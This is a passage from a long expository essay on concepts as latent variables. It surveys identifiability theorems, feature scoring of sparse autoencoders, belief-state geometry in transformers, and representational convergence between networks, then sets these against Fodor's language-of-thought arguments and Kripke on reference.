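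Another way to recover latent variables is to compare data from known conditions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, leave the function from concepts to data almost unrestricted but give the learner class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle". Each class affects some of the concepts, and the concepts are independent of one another given the class. For example, sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates what is unique to sharks from everything that turtles involve, and vice versa.

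This comparison doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. To isolate a concept, Zheng and colleagues require a group of classes in which exactly one class involves that concept and the others together involve every other class-dependent concept. They call this condition *structural diversity*. Adding a class of sleek animals that aren't predators would meet this condition for "predator", because turtles and the new animals would together cover "ocean", "shell" and "sleek body".

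If every class-dependent concept meets the condition, the learner recovers each one up to order and a change of scale. It recovers concepts unaffected by class, such as lighting, as a single block, which is separate from the class-dependent concepts but may mix its own concepts together. The theorem also requires that the estimated model have no more links between classes and concepts than the true one, and that the classes affect the concepts in sufficiently varied ways. One of its conditions uses derivatives with respect to the class variables, which is awkward because these variables are normally discrete, such as whether an animal is a shark.

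The guarantee fails for classes that differ only in combinations of shared features. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry. When only some concepts meet the condition, the pairwise comparisons still separate the concepts that differ between classes.

On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, the recovered concepts correlated more strongly with the true ones than in a comparison without the structural conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on five collections of real images. In pictures of pullovers, the learned variables seemed to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. These results are harder to assess because the true concepts are unknown, so the evidence is that the variables look sensible when changed one at a time. Some concepts in the real images stayed mixed together.

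A class label is another observable, and it helps in the same way as the number word "deux" in the two-page example. But someone has to supply suitable labels. A learner with only the pictures would also have to discover the classes.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend Squires and Ravikumar's framework to data from several conditions, such as environments or medical treatments. Each condition a changes the distribution of the latents c, while the function g that turns latents into observations stays the same. Suppose g is invertible and x = g(c). Then for any condition a and baseline a₀,

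log p(x | a) − log p(x | a₀) = log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

The factor that accounts for stretching by g is the same in both conditions, so it cancels. An agent can calculate the left side from observations alone. Yi and colleagues call the right side the *attribute potential*. Two models that agree on the observations must have matching potentials.

Suppose there are two independent normal latents with variance 1 and a baseline mean of zero. One treatment raises the mean of the first latent by 1, and another raises the mean of the second by 1. The two potentials are c₁ − ½ and c₂ − ½, so together they determine both latents. Since the agent doesn't know which directions the treatments act in, it recovers the latents only up to a linear transformation and a shift. If it saw only the first treatment, it would recover c₁ in this way but have no such guarantee for c₂. With k latents, the agent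 needs at least k conditions besides the baseline, acting in independent directions.

The remaining linear ambiguity still allows hybrids such as A′ and B′, because shifting the means leaves them independent in all three conditions. A treatment that doubled the variance of A alone would rule them out by giving them a covariance of 0.5. More generally, if the latents are independent within each condition and their distributions vary across conditions in enough different ways, the agent recovers each latent separately, up to order and scale.

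Two models could agree on every treatment tried so far and differ on the next, so recovering latents from the observed conditions isn't enough to predict new ones. Yi and colleagues show that the agreement extends to new treatments when known rules relate the new potentials to the old. Suppose 20 treatments can be combined freely, and their effects on the log probabilities of the latents involve only single treatments and pairs. Two models that agree on the baseline, the 20 single treatments and the 190 pairs must then agree on all 1,048,576 combinations. This conclusion fails if three treatments can interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair.

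### Scoring the features of a network

A network trained to predict text may already contain useful latents, and condensation's score can be used to judge candidates extracted from it. In April 2026 a researcher calculated the score for such candidates, apparently the first time anyone had. The initial test used a small *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, trained on the three-word strings. A weighted sum of its internal activity gave the topic with perfect accuracy.

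The score also needs a scope for each feature, which the network doesn't provide. Counting every word that can influence a feature would give all features the same scope. Deleting the topic feature worsens the network's predictions of the second and third words but not the first, which it predicts before reading anything. Defining scope by deletion therefore leaves out the first word and produces the misfiled arrangement that needs too many bits. The researcher instead used mutual information, so that each feature's scope included every word correlated with it. This gave the topic the correct scope and produced a perfect score.

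The larger tests used 50,000 windows of text. They compared three ways of extracting features from the network's activity at the last token (a word or piece of a word): a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which activity varies most), and random directions as a control. The researcher chose a threshold to turn each feature into a yes-or-no variable, used mutual information to assign its scope, and kept the most informative features. Each token also had its own complete record, so the reconstruction rule always held.

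In data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement over storing each token separately. Principal components and random directions did much worse. One concept covered all eight tokens, two covered half of them each, and four covered a neighbouring pair each. Each concept was present 15 per cent of the time, and the best threshold made the features active at the same rate, although the method was not given that rate.

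On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again ranked first and random directions last, both for a small transformer and for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoder's leading feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which covers most of the opening. In a separate check, a language model wrote descriptions of eight features from each method and used them to predict when the features would be active. Average accuracy was 0.62 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.55 for principal components, and guessing would give 0.50. Most of the autoencoder's advantage came from the "once upon a time" feature, which scored 0.95, while its other seven features averaged about 0.57.

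Principal components were clearly the best method on a different task. Each prompt contained five random words from a pool of 50, followed by a repeat of the first, and the network had to continue with the second word. The first and sixth positions therefore shared a variable with 50 possible values, or about 5.6 bits. Each method could use only four yes-or-no features to describe it.

Each of the sparse autoencoder's features picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and was active about 2 per cent of the time. Four such features carry only about 0.56 bits, because all four are off on 92 per cent of prompts. Each principal component was active for roughly a fifth of the pool, so four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits. When the researcher reduced the pool to eight words, the principal components' lead shrank in proportion.

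With fifty features, a sparse autoencoder could identify every word. The researcher argued that this would still be a fault, because condensation calls for one latent for the word, not fifty. That depends on how one counts the features. Adding their entropies separately gives about 7.1 bits instead of 5.6, but the theory assigns a single latent to each scope, so fifty features with the same scope should count as one variable with 50 values. The limit of four features explains the result better than the splitting does.

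In three further tests, no method gave an improvement of more than about 0.1 bits. One used random twelve-token windows from the web, and another used sentence templates with independently filled slots. The third used two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do, so there was no carried digit to find in its activity. Web text may still contain shared concepts that the first test missed. A random window can begin anywhere in a sentence, so its third token, for example, has no regular role. Phrases or clauses might be better observables.

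These experiments compare ways of extracting features and don't test condensation's agreement theorem. Comparing two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points could test the theorem, though differences between their individual features wouldn't be enough to refute it.

### Belief states in transformers

Other researchers start with a process whose latent variables they know and look for them inside a network. In a *hidden Markov model*, a hidden state changes at random at each step and emits a token as it does so. An observer who knows the model can maintain a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current row of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is

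η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule, as with the coin's two biases, except that the latent can change between observations.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on tokens from such processes without showing them the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map, or *probe*, from each network's activity to the correct belief state. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the possible points formed a fractal. The probe recovered this fractal from 64 dimensions of activity, including on data held back from the fit. When the researchers shuffled the pairing between activity and belief states, the recovered points collapsed to the triangle's centre.

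A network could pass this test by representing only its predictions for the next token. To check for this, the researchers used a second process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, like the two switches and the lamp. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this structure only when they combined activity from all of the network's layers.

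These results show that the networks hold the information in the belief state, but not that they represent each hidden state as a separate concept. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same tokens, and the researchers supplied the hidden states when they fitted the probe. The probe would have fitted an invertible linear mixture of the state probabilities equally well. The processes also had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions.

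*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the finding by using belief states to explain how a transformer's attention mechanism moves information. It also reports belief states in recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when several hidden processes produce the data together, transformers learn a separate belief state for each process, in nearly perpendicular parts of their activity. This is closer to having separate concepts, and it takes fewer dimensions. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a full joint belief needs 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need ten in total.

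Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved from small networks to six existing general-purpose language models. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes on later activity recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the hidden Markov model and the language model.

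They also tested whether the models used this information by editing the part of the activity that the probe had found. Predictions stayed about as accurate as before, but substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse. This is evidence, missing from the 2024 experiments, that the belief states help produce the predictions. The results are limited because the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model sometimes did no better than a predictor that looks only at the last letter.

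Jerpelea (2026) used more realistic text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, pushing a language model's activity in one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote ordinary documents. The current direction was the hidden state, which at each token stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the documents alone. A probe of this transformer recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.49 and picked the correct direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made.

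Most of that success doesn't depend on learning the ring. A control network trained on text in which the hidden state could jump to any other state reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. The networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activity for each state, using only tokens from before the first change so that memory of a neighbouring state couldn't create a ring by itself. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best in the network trained on the ring and ranked near the middle in the controls. The ring explained 38 per cent of the variation between states. The average over all orders must be two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent, so the effect is modest.

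All these probes need a known target. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead searches pretrained language models for unknown belief states by looking for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. However, features that each cover a different range of one ordinary variable may also form a triangle, without representing uncertainty between three hidden states.

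### Convergence between networks

If different networks recover the same latents, their internal activity should be similar in some way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. As evidence, they compared vision models with language models on a set of captioned images. For each captioned image, they listed its nearest neighbours in the set, once using the vision model's activity on the images and once using the language model's activity on the captions, and counted how many neighbours appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the models were more capable.

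Three studies from 2026 questioned or narrowed this conclusion. Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for the similarity expected by chance. After this correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but the growth largely disappeared for a global measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap fell sharply on larger collections of images. A third study, by You and colleagues, reported convergence in the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs.

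*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on every distance between inputs must share all nearest neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. Huh and colleagues' claim is about agreement on distances, while their evidence is about shared nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also trace some of the negative results to how the studies measured similarity. The correction for chance can remove a real trend when a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers. In one family of language models, it turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend in the corrected global measure kept its direction, so global convergence remains an open question. Using a fixed number of neighbours partly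 explains the collapse on larger collections, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of a thousand images but the nearest 0.01 per cent of a hundred thousand, which is a much finer comparison. Increasing the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection kept the overlap nearly stable for some types of model.

They are equally cautious about the favourable result from You and colleagues. The shortest network connecting all the inputs always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language models, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap. Training also affects which kinds of agreement appear. In a simplified mathematical model, Shi and colleagues prove that two learners with different objectives come to agree on the order of distances but not on their values. Several predictions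 from their theorems failed on real networks that didn't meet the assumptions.

None of these measures directly tests whether two networks share a latent in the sense of the agreement theorems, which require only that each latent be computable from the other. Two networks could both represent the topic of the three words perfectly but emphasise different private details. Their lists of neighbours would then differ, though a probe would find the topic in both. Two networks could also agree on most neighbours but differ on a rare distinction that hardly affects distances.

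Shared training data could also explain much of the similarity. Networks trained on the same web pages learn similar predictive distributions, so by the theorems we should expect them to share some latents. Even separate collections of images and text reflect similar human choices about what to record. If similarity increases with network size, that could mean that larger networks model the world better, or that they fit those choices better.

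Experiments with planted processes give better control. Balcells and colleagues found the same belief states in six models from three developers, using mostly new processes that were unlikely to appear in the training data. The models can't simply have memorised these processes, although they may have learned similar general methods of prediction from similar text. In Jerpelea's experiment, the networks had the same design, but only the one trained on ring-shaped changes arranged the states in the correct order. This shows that statistics in the training data can shape a representation, but not that networks trained on different data would form matching representations.

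A more direct test would plant the same latent in two collections of text with different authors, subjects and languages, and train one network on each. If the latents the two networks learned could be computed from each other, and this agreement disappeared when one collection lacked the planted latent, overlap in the original text couldn't explain the agreement. The networks would also have to make nearly the same predictions on a common set of new observations, as the agreement theorems require.

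## How latent variables differ from fixed symbols

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think concepts are more like words than like variables. On their view, a person who has the concept of a dog has a mental symbol that stands for dogs, and that symbol stays the same no matter how much the person's expectations about dogs change. William of Ockham developed a version of this idea around 1323, and Jerry Fodor gave it its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975).

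The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a mental language, "Mentalese", whose words combine into sentences. A sentence's meaning depends on its words and their arrangement. Someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale has a Mentalese sentence for each belief, and a rule of inference turns the pair into "Moby Dick is a mammal". In Fodor's version, the rule responds only to the form of the sentences, much as a computer checks a proof without using the meanings of its symbols. This would explain how a physical object can reason, because well-chosen rules derive only true sentences from true sentences.

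In 1976, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a similar claim about machines. They proposed that a *physical symbol system*, which builds, copies and alters structures made of symbols, has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything with general intelligence must be such a system.

### What symbols explain

Anyone who can think "Ann loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Ann". If thoughts are sentences, this is because both sentences use the same three symbols and the same rule of combination. A finite stock of symbols also yields an unlimited number of thoughts. Someone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on until memory runs out. Inference has the same regularity, since a single operation can infer "p" from any sentence of the form "p and q". Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as the recombinable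 elements of deliberate, conscious thought.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used these facts in 1988 to argue against neural networks as a replacement for symbols. They accepted that a network could represent both "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann". But a network could just as well represent only the first, so the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain why every mind we know of can represent both.

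The same complaint applies to a latent variable model with a fixed list of variables. Such a model could include a yes-or-no variable for "Ann loves Bob" but none for "Bob loves Ann". Covering every ordered pair among ten people takes 90 variables, and an eleventh person adds 20 more. The definition of a latent variable doesn't require these variables to have anything in common. Some critics reply that people think less systematically than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and others that evolution would favour systematic minds whatever they were made of. Even if evolution explains why minds are systematic, a theory of concepts still has to explain how they are, and 90 unrelated variables are unlikely to do that.

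Symbols also had some practical success. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) describes how early expert systems in medicine stored concepts in a hierarchy, with arteries, veins and capillaries under "blood vessel", and drew conclusions by moving up and down it. But people had to choose the categories and their attributes, and getting this knowledge out of human experts became one of the main obstacles to early AI. Rules for combining symbols don't determine which symbols a system should have, whereas the latent-variable account is a theory of which concepts a system should form.

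### "Dog" on each account

The table compares the two accounts of a single concept. The symbolic column follows Fodor's later view, *conceptual atomism*, which holds that a simple concept has no internal structure and gets its content from its relation to the world.

| | "Dog" as a fixed symbol | "Dog" as a latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes its content | a causal link to dogs | its place in the agent's probabilities |
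| Graded membership | none in the symbol itself | a probability that this animal is a dog |
| New evidence | changes the beliefs that contain the symbol | changes the probabilities of the variable's values |
| Same concept in two agents | both symbols stand for dogs | each agent's variable is a function of the other's |
| A change of ontology | the symbol can stay as it was | the agent may or may not be able to compute the old variable from the new ones |

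"Graded membership" in the second row can mean either how probable it is that something belongs to a category or how typical it is of that category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. But nobody doubts that a plum is a fruit, so its lower typicality can't be a lower probability of membership. In a latent variable model, typicality is better matched by the probability of the features given the category. Likewise, the owner of a dog that never barks can be certain that it's a dog while regarding it as an unusual one. A theory of symbols needs an addition to explain typicality, such as a stored prototype attached to the symbol.

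Resemblance to a typical case doesn't determine what category something belongs to. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. A latent variable model can give the same answer if it includes the surgery. Normally, looking like a raccoon might multiply the odds that an animal is a raccoon by 1,000. But if the surgeon could have given any animal of that size the same appearance, that appearance is equally probable for a dog and a raccoon, so it doesn't change the odds. A model that treats appearance as an independent feature of a category, as Anderson's does, would get this wrong. The right answer therefore depends on how the agent's variables relate to one another, not just on having a latent called "dog".

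The accounts treat new evidence more similarly than the table suggests. If the latent is the set of statistical facts about dogs in general, as Wentworth and Lorell propose, a discovery about canine DNA gives the agent information about the variable's value but doesn't change the variable, just as it doesn't change the symbol. But after meeting a dog that climbs trees, someone who reasons with symbols needs a further rule to decide how far to change their expectations about other dogs, while for someone who reasons with latent variables, the joint distribution already determines this.

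It is harder to say when two agents share a latent than when they share a fixed symbol. The *theory theory*, the view that a concept gets its content from its role in a person's theory of the subject, has a similar problem. No two people have quite the same theory of dogs, so the view threatens to imply that no two people share the concept. The translation results reduce this threat. Alice and Bob can disagree about whether dogs make good company and still share a latent for what dogs look and sound like, provided they make the same predictions about looks and sounds. Atomism allows two people to disagree about almost everything about dogs and still both think about dogs, which seems true of real people.

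Latent variables have the advantage over fixed symbols when the ontology changes. According to work by the psychologist Susan Carey, children come to distinguish weight from density only after they develop a theory of matter. Atomism about concepts gives no obvious way to decide whether the child's old symbol "heavy" stands for weight, density, or neither. With latent variables, one can ask how much of the old variable an agent can compute from the new ones. The relationship can be exact even if the old concept doesn't match any single new one. For example, if the child's "heavy" was some blend of weight and density, an adult who knows both quantities for an object can work out what the child would have said, but can't do so from either one alone.

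### Pet fish

Fodor and others used the phrase "pet fish" to argue against prototype theories of concepts. A typical pet is a cat or a dog and a typical fish is a cod or a trout, but a typical pet fish is a small, brightly coloured goldfish or guppy. Neither prototype includes bright colours. If the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words, and prototypes don't combine in this way, then prototypes can't be the meanings of words.

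The objection is correct about averages. The table describes two imaginary towns and the wild fish in their rivers.

| Animals | First town | Of these, bright | Second town | Of these, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet cats and dogs | 90 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| pet parrots | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| pet fish | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| wild fish | 190 | 0 | 190 | 10 |

In each of two towns, 10 per cent of pets and 5 per cent of fish are bright. Every pet fish is bright in the first town, but none is in the second. No formula that uses only these two percentages, whether it averages them or combines them some other way, can give the correct percentage of bright pet fish for both towns.

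An agent with a joint distribution over the animals doesn't need such a formula, because it can condition on both "pet" and "fish" to get the answer for its own town. With a *generative model*, which describes how the observations come about, it can do this even for combinations it has never seen. Suppose people keep an animal if it is either cuddly or bright. All the cats and dogs are cuddly, none of the fish are, and one fish in twenty is bright. Then the only fish people keep are the bright ones, as in the first town. An agent that knew these facts could predict that pet fish would be bright before anyone had kept one.

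This answers the objection by separating two possible senses of "meaning". "Pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish, which depends only on the two words and how they combine. The agent's expectations about how such animals look depend on its whole model, as they should, because the colour of goldfish is a fact about animals and their owners, not about English. Some psychologists make a similar division, giving each concept a core for combining and a separate prototype for quick judgements, but they then have to explain what the core contains.

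The phrase "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" seems to have no prototype, and Fodor also counted this against prototype theory. A generative model can handle the phrase easily. If the day of purchase has no bearing on a chair's shape, then the probability of any shape given "chair" and "Wednesday" equals its probability given "chair" alone, so the agent expects ordinary chairs.

These replies still rely partly on symbolic operations. Conditioning on "pet and fish" uses a logical operation, and anyone who can form that combination can form "pet and bird" the same way. A table of joint probabilities covers only combinations of the variables it already lists, so the model needs something that generates variables to cover new individuals and relations.

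### Functions that generate latent variables

Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, propose that concepts are stochastic functions. These are pieces of program that take an input and return an output partly by chance. They write the functions in Church, a programming language that adds random choices to an ordinary language for defining functions. Their main example is a table-tennis tournament, which needs four definitions:

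- Each person has a strength, drawn once from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3.
- In each game, each person has a 10 per cent chance of being lazy.
- A team's strength in a game is the sum of its players' strengths, with the strength of any lazy player halved.
- The stronger team wins.

None of the definitions mentions a particular player. When the agent asks about someone new, the first function creates a latent variable for that person's strength, and the others connect it to results. A function for "x loves y" would replace the 90 variables for ten people in the same way. A model that can apply this function to Ann and Bob can also apply it to Bob and Ann, unless someone writes the function to accept Ann only in first place. A grammar could contain the same kind of arbitrary restriction. Functions can also call themselves. Goodman and colleagues define a toy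 model of eye colour in which a person usually takes the colour of one parent. The function calls itself to find that parent's colour, and repeats this for as many generations as a question requires.

Inferences about a latent variable come in degrees. If Ann beats Bob and both tried their hardest, the expected value of Ann's strength rises from 10 to about 11.7. Beating Bob twice more adds nothing if nobody is ever lazy, whereas beating three different opponents raises it to about 13.1. If Ann was trying but Bob was lazy in their only game, the expected value rises only to about 10.4, because her win was likely anyway.

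Gerstenberg and Goodman compared the program's estimates of one player's strength with people's judgements for 20 patterns of results. The estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the average judgement and a median correlation of 0.92 with individual participants' judgements. In a second experiment, a commentator who always told the truth then revealed that a player had been lazy in a particular game. The same definitions predicted the revised judgements with a correlation of 0.97. These results are good evidence that people can combine a small set of concepts in new ways and still weigh evidence sensibly, but weaker evidence about how people form concepts, because the experimenters told participants at the start that strength was fixed and that players had a 10 per cent chance of underperforming.

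Goodman and colleagues borrow from the symbolic tradition. A name such as 'bob in Church is a pure symbol, whose only property is that it equals itself and no other symbol. It contains no information about Bob, and the program uses it only to store and look up his strength. Functions also call one another by name, and rules of combination determine what each complete expression means. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call this a language of thought with probabilities added, which is close to the proposal's own name. But Goodman and colleagues don't treat a concept such as "strength" as an atom. The word is a label for a function, and the concept's content comes from the function's definition and the inferences it supports.

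Church doesn't determine how to divide a model into functions. *A summary of condensation* describes concepts as chunks of a generative model that fit together, and points out that the division often seems arbitrary. For example, a programmer could replace each player's strength with the sum of two independent skills, each with mean 5 and standard deviation about 2.1. The program would then contain two concepts instead of one, but all its forecasts about the tournament would stay the same. Rules of combination give no reason to prefer either version, but condensation's scores favor the single strength because no result depends on one skill without the other.

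### Can anyone learn a new concept?

Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses. Suppose a learner guesses that a word applies to things that are green or triangular. To test this hypothesis, they must be able to think of things as green or triangular, which means they already have the concept they are supposed to be learning. He thought there was no other way to learn a concept, so he concluded that people don't learn concepts at all.

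His conclusions changed. In 1981 he allowed that people can learn complex concepts by assembling them from simpler ones, but he held that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, which made nearly all of them innate, notoriously including "carburettor". By "innate" he meant only "not learned". He accepted that nobody has the concept of a carburettor at birth and that acquiring it takes some experience. By 2008 he denied that even complex concepts can be learned, but suggested that people might acquire unlearned concepts through biological processes that psychology can't describe.

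The argument applies to any theory on which people have concepts, with or without a mental language. That includes theories that treat concepts as latent variables, so the argument gives no reason to prefer symbols. A Bayesian learner has to assign a prior probability to every model it may later adopt, which looks very much like having all the concepts in advance.

The reply is that an agent can be able to represent a latent without using it. There are 32,767 ways to divide the sixteen possible three-word strings into two groups, and one of them separates animals from tools. An agent that can form any of these divisions can represent the topic before it has seen a single string. But it doesn't group strings by topic, use the topic in predictions or store anything under it, and it doesn't use the other 32,766 divisions either. Being able to form the division is therefore not enough for the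 agent to have the concept of a tool.

A learner doesn't need to consider the possibilities one at a time. In the model where strings start new categories, a fresh category contains no description of tools. After "saw hammer saw", the probability that the next word is "saw" is 3/7, compared with 2/7 for "hammer" and 1/7 for each of the animals. The agent would get the same probabilities by weighing infinitely many hypotheses about the category's word probabilities, but it only has to keep four counts. Fodor's argument requires the learner to bring the correct hypothesis to mind before testing it, and no step of this procedure does that.

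The counts respond to the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. This makes counting a rational process, which is a reason to call it learning, though he could answer that it is merely causal, like catching a cold. Some concepts also depend on understanding what other people say. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence give the example of purgatory, which people pick up from stories and sermons. It's hard to see how a purely biological process could produce that concept only in people who have heard them.

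Part of Fodor's argument holds, because updating probabilities within a fixed class of models can't lead an agent to a latent outside that class. But the class can be very large. Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017) describe learners that build an infinite set of possible rules from a few components and then use statistics to choose among them. The language Church goes further, because its underlying formal system can express any computation. With such a language, Fodor's conclusion becomes that a learner must begin with the ability to write any program, which is much less surprising than the claim that the concept of a carburettor is innate. The difficulty is then finding the right program. If each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, the data must be about 10³⁰ times more likely under a concept that takes 100 extra bits than under the simpler alternative before the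 two become equally probable.

An agent can also enlarge its space of outcomes, as it must to represent a coin's bias. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, so Fodor could call it acquisition without learning. But if the agent adds the new variable because it shortens its description of the data, it has a reason for the step, and "learning" seems the right word. The distinction between possible latents and latents in use is therefore a reply to the claim that people already have their concepts. It doesn't show that learning can go beyond what the learner can construct, and probably no argument could show that.

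### What a latent refers to

A latent's probabilities describe a role that more than one thing in the world may fill. Suppose Alice has flipped a coin in London many times and is confident that its bias is 0.8, and a coin in Paris has the same bias. Everything in her model fits the Paris coin equally well, but her latent is about the London coin because that coin produced her flips. She could add locations to the model, but a similar enough coin in a similar enough place would fit the new model too.

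The role we associate with a name may best fit something other than the name's bearer. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined people who know nothing about Kurt Gödel except that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. In Kripke's example, a man called Schmitt actually made the discovery, and Gödel killed him and published his work. If "Gödel" meant "whoever discovered incompleteness", these people would be talking about Schmitt. Kripke thought it obvious that they would instead be saying false things about Gödel, though researchers have since asked whether everybody shares this intuition. He concluded that a name works like a tag, connected to its bearer by a causal chain rather than a description. Atomists extend this view to concepts such as "dog".

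If an agent defines a latent purely by its statistical role, Kripke's objection applies, because the wrong thing could fit that role, as Schmidt fits the description associated with Gödel. Someone who thinks concepts are latents can adopt Kripke's solution by adding that a latent refers to whatever produced the observations it was inferred from. Neither Wentworth and Lorell's definitions nor Eisenstat's include this condition.

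The addition raises another problem because every observation has many causes. When someone sees and hears a dog, the causes include the light entering the eye, the dog and the dog's parents. Mediation may help to choose among them. The sight of a tail and the sound of a bark reach the brain by different routes, and the dog explains why they occur together. The light explains only the sight. The dog's parents influence both, but they leave some of the dependence unexplained, because their other puppies look and sound different. A latent that makes the observations independent therefore fits the dog better than it fits earlier or later causes. Mediation doesn't distinguish the dog from an exact duplicate elsewhere, so that still requires a fact about causes.

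Symbols need a theory of reference as much as latent variables do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the best developed attempts to explain in physical terms how a mental symbol comes to stand for something have serious problems that nobody knows how to solve. It adds that these attempts usually apply equally well to brain states and words of Mentalese. If one of them succeeded, it could presumably explain the reference of latent variables too. The argument from reference therefore shows that a theory of concepts needs more than probabilities. It favours symbols only to the extent that atomists never expected an agent's beliefs to determine what a concept refers to.

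### "Symbolic" as a matter of degree

In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski uses "symbolic" in another sense, one that is compatible with latent variables. He connects it with local relevance, the property that a small part of a representation is enough to answer a typical question. For example, a reader can learn a paper's topic from its title and abstract, and a clerk can work out someone's age from the birth date on an identity card. Judging the mood of a party, by contrast, means combining many faint cues. Artificial neural networks also tend to spread a piece of content across many numbers, with a lot of repetition.

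In this sense, a representation can be more or less symbolic, and it can be symbolic for some questions but not others. For the three-word strings, the code whose first digit gives the topic is more symbolic with respect to the topic than the scrambled code, though both consist entirely of 0s and 1s. How symbolic a representation is does not depend on whether it is made of discrete marks.

Demski's sense bears on an old dispute between Fodor and researchers who model the mind with neural networks. Paul Smolensky and others designed networks that represent something like "Ann loves Bob" as a single pattern of activity. No part of the pattern is the symbol "Ann", but a suitable computation can extract it. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a true constituent has to be present whenever the whole is, as the word "Ann" is present in the written sentence. Local relevance makes this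 a matter of degree, measured by how much of the pattern one has to read to find out about Ann. Fodor inferred that the mind has constituents from the systematic way people think. Demski's account also suggests why it might have them, because they can emerge when an agent organises information so that it can retrieve what it needs without reading the rest.

Good organisation in this sense yields separate pieces but not, so far, a grammar for combining them. Demski says in a footnote that local relevance doesn't yet explain grammar-like phenomena, and guesses that the explanation has to do with what he calls transparency. Suppose, for example, that whether one person loves another depends on the first person's tastes and the second person's charms. A well-organised agent could store everyone's tastes and charms as separate latents. It would then need a function that turns Ann's tastes and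 Bob's charms into an answer, and another for Bob's tastes and Ann's charms. The probabilistic version of condensation doesn't favour using the same function for both, because its scores penalise latents but not the functions that rebuild the observables. For ten people, an agent could use 90 unrelated functions, one for each ordered pair, and score just as well as one that reused a single function.

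The string version should do better here, because it counts the length of the top program. If each function took 50 bits to write, 90 of them would take 4,500 bits, while a single general function would take 50 bits plus the bits needed to apply it to different pairs. The program for Gillen's picture of two red squares already does something like this on a small scale, combining one string for "red square" with two positions. It is an open question whether rewarding short programs would produce anything as rich as Mentalese, but it does give an agent a reason to prefer general rules, which Fodor's theory takes as given.

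### Wanting things that may not exist

People use concepts to say what they want as well as what they expect. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers an agent that maximises its expected *utility*, a number that measures how much it values each outcome. Most of what people value is latent. They care about trees, cars and other people's happiness rather than patterns of light on their retinas. So the inputs to a person's utility function are latent variables in their model of the world.

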